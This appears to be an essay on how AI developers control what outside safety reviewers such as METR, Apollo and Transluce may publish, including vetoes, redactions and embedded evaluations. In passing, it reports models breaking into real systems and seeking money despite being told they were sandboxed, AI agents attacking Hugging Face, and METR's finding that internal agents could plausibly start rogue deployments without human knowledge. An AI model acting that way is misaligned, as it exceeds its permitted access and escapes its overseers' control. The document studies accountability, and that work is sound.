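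Candour of this kind is real evidence, but it applies most strongly to the kind of fact Anthropic disclosed. Many of these failures were human or technical errors that the company had fixed, and it could add that it had found no sign of serious harm. Some would have been hard to keep quiet. For example, an outsider had reported the misused access key, and Anthropic had already told the organisations affected by the break-ins. An unresolved case of a model behaving badly could be much more damaging, and a company might hide it while being open about errors it had fixed. Claude's description of the missing incident as unusually informative about alignment fits that possibility, but it would also fit if the details were unusually dangerous to publish.

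The private wording about the factor of two is the best evidence for the sceptical reading, because it shows that Anthropic gave METR a less reassuring account than it gave the public, on a point that its own policy treats as important. The difference was modest, and Anthropic let METR reveal it. It still shows that a company can be open about embarrassing accidents without being fully open about how close it is to a threshold.

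Some of the worst omissions in this period were unintentional. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts in July and disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff found transcripts that the search had missed. These contained a fourth case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic had therefore published two reports in February on the risks of Opus 4.6 without knowing that an early version had broken into someone's system.

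Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further cases as severe. The search makes another missed break-in of the same kind less likely, but it does little to answer other questions about the incidents. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered questions about whether anyone had warned it beforehand, what the models' reasoning showed, and how one model had tried to obtain money and how close it came.

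An outside reviewer could assess the redacted incident without Anthropic having to publish the details. The reviewer could read the account, compare it with the original records, and say publicly whether the incident was more serious than the failures described in the report and whether it changed the risk rating. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested such a review but had not done so when Anthropic published the report.

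## August 2025 to November 2026: who controls what reviewers may publish

Developers attach conditions when they show reviewers confidential evidence. The developer usually reads the review before publication and may ask the reviewer to remove material, and under some agreements it can block the whole text. A reviewer's opinion that a company's redactions are justified is weaker evidence if the company could have edited it.

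Publication review can give a developer several powers over a reviewer's text. A veto lets the developer block the text entirely. A right of redaction lets it remove particular facts, but it must let the rest appear. A right of delay lets it hold the text back, for instance until it has fixed a flaw. In return, the reviewer may get the right to tell readers that the developer used one of these powers and whether that mattered.

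### From the GPT-5 report to the reviews of Anthropic

METR evaluated GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in August 2025. OpenAI describes such work as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods, and METR chose to estimate how long a task the model could complete. Because OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the evaluation, its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before METR could publish it.

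A company's right to approve a review causes problems even if the company never abuses it. If a reviewer writes, "The company removed two figures, but our conclusions are unchanged," the company must approve that sentence too and could ask the reviewer to remove it. A reviewer who expects the company to object to a harsh paragraph may also soften it in the first draft, and no list of changes would show this.

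Anthropic appears to have used its own publication review lightly. In October 2025 it made no changes to METR's text, and the passage on training changes that METR reworded in March 2026 still contained METR's objection. However, METR (2025) noted that its review and Anthropic's report both went through several revisions as the two organisations exchanged arguments and evidence. Reviewers should revise when they learn something new, but readers can't tell which changes came from better evidence and which from a wish to stay on good terms.

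METR also found a way to keep criticism public when a company corrects its report. METR (2026) published both of its March reviews, with an appendix on the differences. In May, METR (2026) again published two versions and recommended the original. If METR had published only the updated review, readers might never have learned how Anthropic miscounted its staff survey.

Anthropic still had a general veto, which it did not use, over METR's October 2026 review of the section on misalignment. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes, mostly to wording, in response to Anthropic's feedback. Even an unused veto can influence reviewers, because they know about it while they write, but readers who are told about it can take it into account. Jurkovic and colleagues expected future reviews to have different terms.

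### The Frontier Risk Report

METR had already published one large report without giving any company a veto. Its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR describes a process with four steps:

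1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and nonpublic information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its nonpublic information METR could publish. It could have details redacted or presented anonymously.
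4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date, as a courtesy. It made minor edits in response to their comments.

The companies therefore had control over the evidence but not over METR's conclusions. METR judged that in February and March 2026 internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them highly robust. None of the four companies had the right to remove that judgment. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit certain evaluation reports for approval.

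However, until a company approved the release of its information, it could leave the project silently, for any reason. A company that disliked its private report could have withdrawn and taken its evidence with it. Readers can't know whether any company took part besides the four that stayed to the end. METR also admitted that its need for good working relationships affected smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. A customer or regulator might have found those comparisons the most useful part of the report.

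### How a redaction statement works

METR opened the report with a redaction statement, telling readers that the companies had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. METR calls such a statement "qualified" if it reports an important removal. Financial auditors use the same word for an opinion that names a problem in a company's accounts, as opposed to a clean opinion.

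Suppose METR learns that Company B's monitor reads only 40% of what the company's agents do. The company and the figure are invented. The table shows what could happen to the figure before publication.

| What happens | Redaction statement | What a reader learns about Company B |
|---|---|---|
| B lets METR write that "one company" monitors less than half of its agents' activity | Clean | Roughly what METR found, but not that it concerns B |
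| B removes the figure, but METR has enough other evidence for its conclusion | Clean | Nothing |
| B removes the figure, and METR's conclusion depends on it | Qualified | That important evidence is missing, and perhaps its subject |
| B leaves the project before approving any disclosures | Clean | Nothing, not even that B took part |
| B never tells METR about the gap | Clean | Nothing |

A reviewer can give a clean statement even if the companies removed a lot of material. METR disclosed that the companies had removed "a number of interesting pieces of color" supporting its key claims, and that it had not thought these removals important enough to mention individually. It called the decision about what to mention a subjective judgement, so another reviewer with the same evidence might have given a qualified statement.

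The statement also covers only METR's conclusions, which were about rogue deployments across the industry. A redaction that hardly affected those conclusions could be decisive for someone who wanted to know whether Company B was safe enough to handle a hospital's records.

### Promises and negotiations in autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised reviewers more freedom. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said reviewers should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said reviewers should have "editorial independence". Both companies were planning embedded evaluations, in which reviewers work inside a company with access to its internal systems.

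Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that the two companies had meanwhile sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. It relied on two unnamed people familiar with the talks. Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026) reported that both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have moved on from that position.

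Anthropic replied that this account did not fit all its work. It said that reviewers it had worked with before decide their own methods, their findings and what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. The claim about previous reviewers appears to conflict with the terms of a review that METR published a week later. METR had worked with Anthropic for over a year, but their contract for that review allowed Anthropic to veto it. Anthropic may have been describing its usual practice or the terms it was about to announce.

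OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and reviewers can say when it has made large cuts. *Контроль публикаций отчетов о рисках ИИ OpenAI и Anthropic*, a Russian-language summary of the Reuters story, describes outside researchers' report on an attack by OpenAI's autonomous agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reportedly went beyond removing nonpublic information and changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis. The researchers said the main conclusions stayed the same.

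Changes of tone and emphasis are hard to record in a redaction statement. If a company persuades a reviewer to move "the monitor failed for nine hours" from the summary to an appendix, nobody has redacted anything and the conclusions may be identical, but the many people who read only the summary will miss the failure. It therefore matters a great deal whether the reviewer was free to refuse the change.

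### The agreements of October and November

METR published its approach to risk assessment on 14 October. In its next assessment, it followed that approach by keeping the right to tell readers whether the company had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

A day later, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic's evaluators other than METR get less access and narrower rights to publish.

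On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the protocols include disclosure periods, and OpenAI can ask for a delay in publication.

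The table compares the terms of several arrangements.

| Arrangement | Veto | Redaction | Delay | Reviewer's right to disclose redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's GPT-5 report, August 2025 | Yes | Through the approval right | Through the approval right | Unclear |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | No | Each company's own nonpublic information | None; one week's notice | Yes |
| METR's review on misalignment, October 2026 | Yes | Any part of the review | Through the veto | METR stated that Anthropic made no redactions |
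| METR's assessment of research acceleration, November 2026 | No, under the terms announced in October | Any nonpublic information | Unclear | Yes, including whether findings depended on them |
| Anthropic's agreements with new firms | Yes, at first | Through the sign-off | Through the sign-off | Unclear |
| OpenAI and Transluce | No | Nonpublic information, and all results on internal-only models | On request | Yes, if the restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |
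| OpenAI and Apollo Research | No | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | On request | Yes, including the effect on conclusions |

Some of the most important limits in OpenAI's agreements are outside the redaction clauses. For six weeks starting in early December, Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation. Its staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce cannot publish any results on such models. A reviewer who receives a redaction request can weigh the importance of the particular fact, but this ban covers all results on internal models before anyone knows what they are. Outsiders have no other way to test these models.

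Transluce has some protection against misuse of these terms. It will publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI declined, and explain how this affected its conclusions. It can take disputes over redactions to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings, so at least one body with authority over the company would know if OpenAI removed something alarming, though the public would have to trust it to act.

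The main restriction on Apollo is that it cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for most of May. Apollo could look for logs that prove this, if it has access to them. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm it formally. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could tell readers so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but it could not report what the engineer had said.

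The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an engineer can misremember or know only some of the facts. Anthropic's mistaken answer about training pressure in 2025 shows how easily this happens. But the rule also gives OpenAI control over one of the best sources on unmarked omissions. OpenAI's refusal to confirm something will look suspicious only if Apollo can describe the subject clearly enough for readers to see why it matters.

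Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such conditions "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. Readers should be able to tell from them which questions Apollo answered and which it could not assess.

### The new terms in use

METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the best evidence so far of how such terms work. METR relied on Anthropic for access, but it could still publicly contradict the company on the early-warning threshold in the accompanying review.

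METR stopped collecting evidence on 29 October and published on 5 November, so Anthropic's publication review cannot have delayed the finished text by more than about a week.

Anthropic used its power over evidence much more heavily. It could redact any nonpublic information, not just trade secrets or dangerous details. Because Anthropic removed so much, METR went well beyond a one-sentence redaction statement and described every redaction that was important to its conclusions, either in its table of evidence or at the relevant point in the text.

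This is a considerable improvement on the statement in May, when readers of the *Frontier Risk Report* could not tell how much supporting detail the companies had removed. Readers of the November assessment know that they are missing most of the best evidence, and they know roughly what kinds of evidence were left out.

METR's access began in August, two months before Anthropic announced its new arrangement, so later assessments may work somewhat differently.

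### Leaks between competitors

The developers' main argument for control is that an evaluator who works with several companies could carry secrets from one to another. METR has worked on pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Its staff could leak a secret just by asking a question. For example, an evaluator who asked OpenAI's engineers why they hadn't tried a particular training method might reveal that Anthropic had tried it successfully.

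Reuters reports that the companies discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include disclosure of conflicts of interest and "cool off periods".

METR had described its own precautions in February 2026. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers evaluating a model see the model's output. It trains new staff with mock questioning and keeps a log of slips and near-misses. These measures reduce the danger but do not remove it. METR's *Updates* list two security incidents in 2026: attackers stole an access key for public models, and attackers later probed METR's infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case.

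The fear of leaks is therefore reasonable, but it justifies some controls much better than others. A company can reduce the risk by vetting evaluators, restricting what they can copy and redacting secrets from their reports. A veto over conclusions does not stop an evaluator from talking privately to a rival, and a sentence such as "we think the risk is higher than the company says" does not usually contain a trade secret. A company that demands a veto because it fears leaks needs to explain why redaction would not be enough.

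An employee who sits with the evaluators might prevent a leak, but would probably also make other employees less willing to tell the evaluators about a problem.

### Trade secrets that are also evidence

Critics answer that redaction can hide the risk, because reviewers often most need the information that a company most wants to protect. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. An early example was Anthropic's estimate of its growth in effective compute, which METR considered both material and rightly redacted.

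Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It says evaluators with deep access can instead see this information on the public's behalf and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that publishing only conclusions is not enough while the science is so unsettled. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, accepts that outsiders will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should not also have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. In Cotra's view, if reviewers publish as much evidence as possible, other scientists can reach their own conclusions and see which reviewers are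 competent and which are too friendly to the companies.

Cotra also wants companies to learn from one another's safety work, and notes that they do this mainly through public documents, because private exchanges between competitors are socially and legally difficult. This is the sharpest disagreement with the developers, who redact some details to stop rivals from learning from them. The conflict is smaller for safety techniques than for faster ways to train a model. If Anthropic published a better way to monitor its agents, a competitor could copy it and everyone might be safer.

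A redacted report can meet Cotra's standard when reviewers work hard to publish what they can. Cotra concedes that METR did not share its prompts or code from the Hugging Face investigation, but thinks a careful reader of the report could interpret the findings about as well as its authors. METR could not publish enough for readers of its November assessment to do the same. This is probably in large part because investigating one incident requires fewer commercial secrets than measuring how quickly a company is improving its unreleased models.

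OpenAI's agreement with Apollo rules out redactions made merely because a finding is unfavourable. This is only partial protection, because unfavourable findings often rely on confidential evidence, which OpenAI could remove for a legitimate reason and still benefit from removing. Apollo's right to explain how a redaction affects its conclusions is more useful.

### Dependence on access

Reviewers also depend on companies for access, which the companies can refuse. One reader of METR's summary of the *Frontier Risk Report* commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". Government testers can be in a similar position. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

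Payment from a developer can add to a reviewer's dependence. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, but it pays Accenture for its evaluation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Some other evaluators are more financially independent. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI is covering the computing costs. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. However, neither organisation can use its own money to buy access to an unreleased model.

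Access was the main complaint about OpenAI's November agreements. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce states that its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem able to talk to employees, who she said "help you find your blind spots". If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

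OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. In September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to outside evaluation but sets no clear method. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for evaluators to have full independence, broad access and protection against retaliation.

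Until someone sets such standards, a company can give reviewers broad publication rights and still limit what they find by withholding material. A redaction statement cannot cover a Slack message that the reviewer could never read. Transluce has promised to list the requests that OpenAI refuses, which would give readers some warning if Transluce knows what to ask for.
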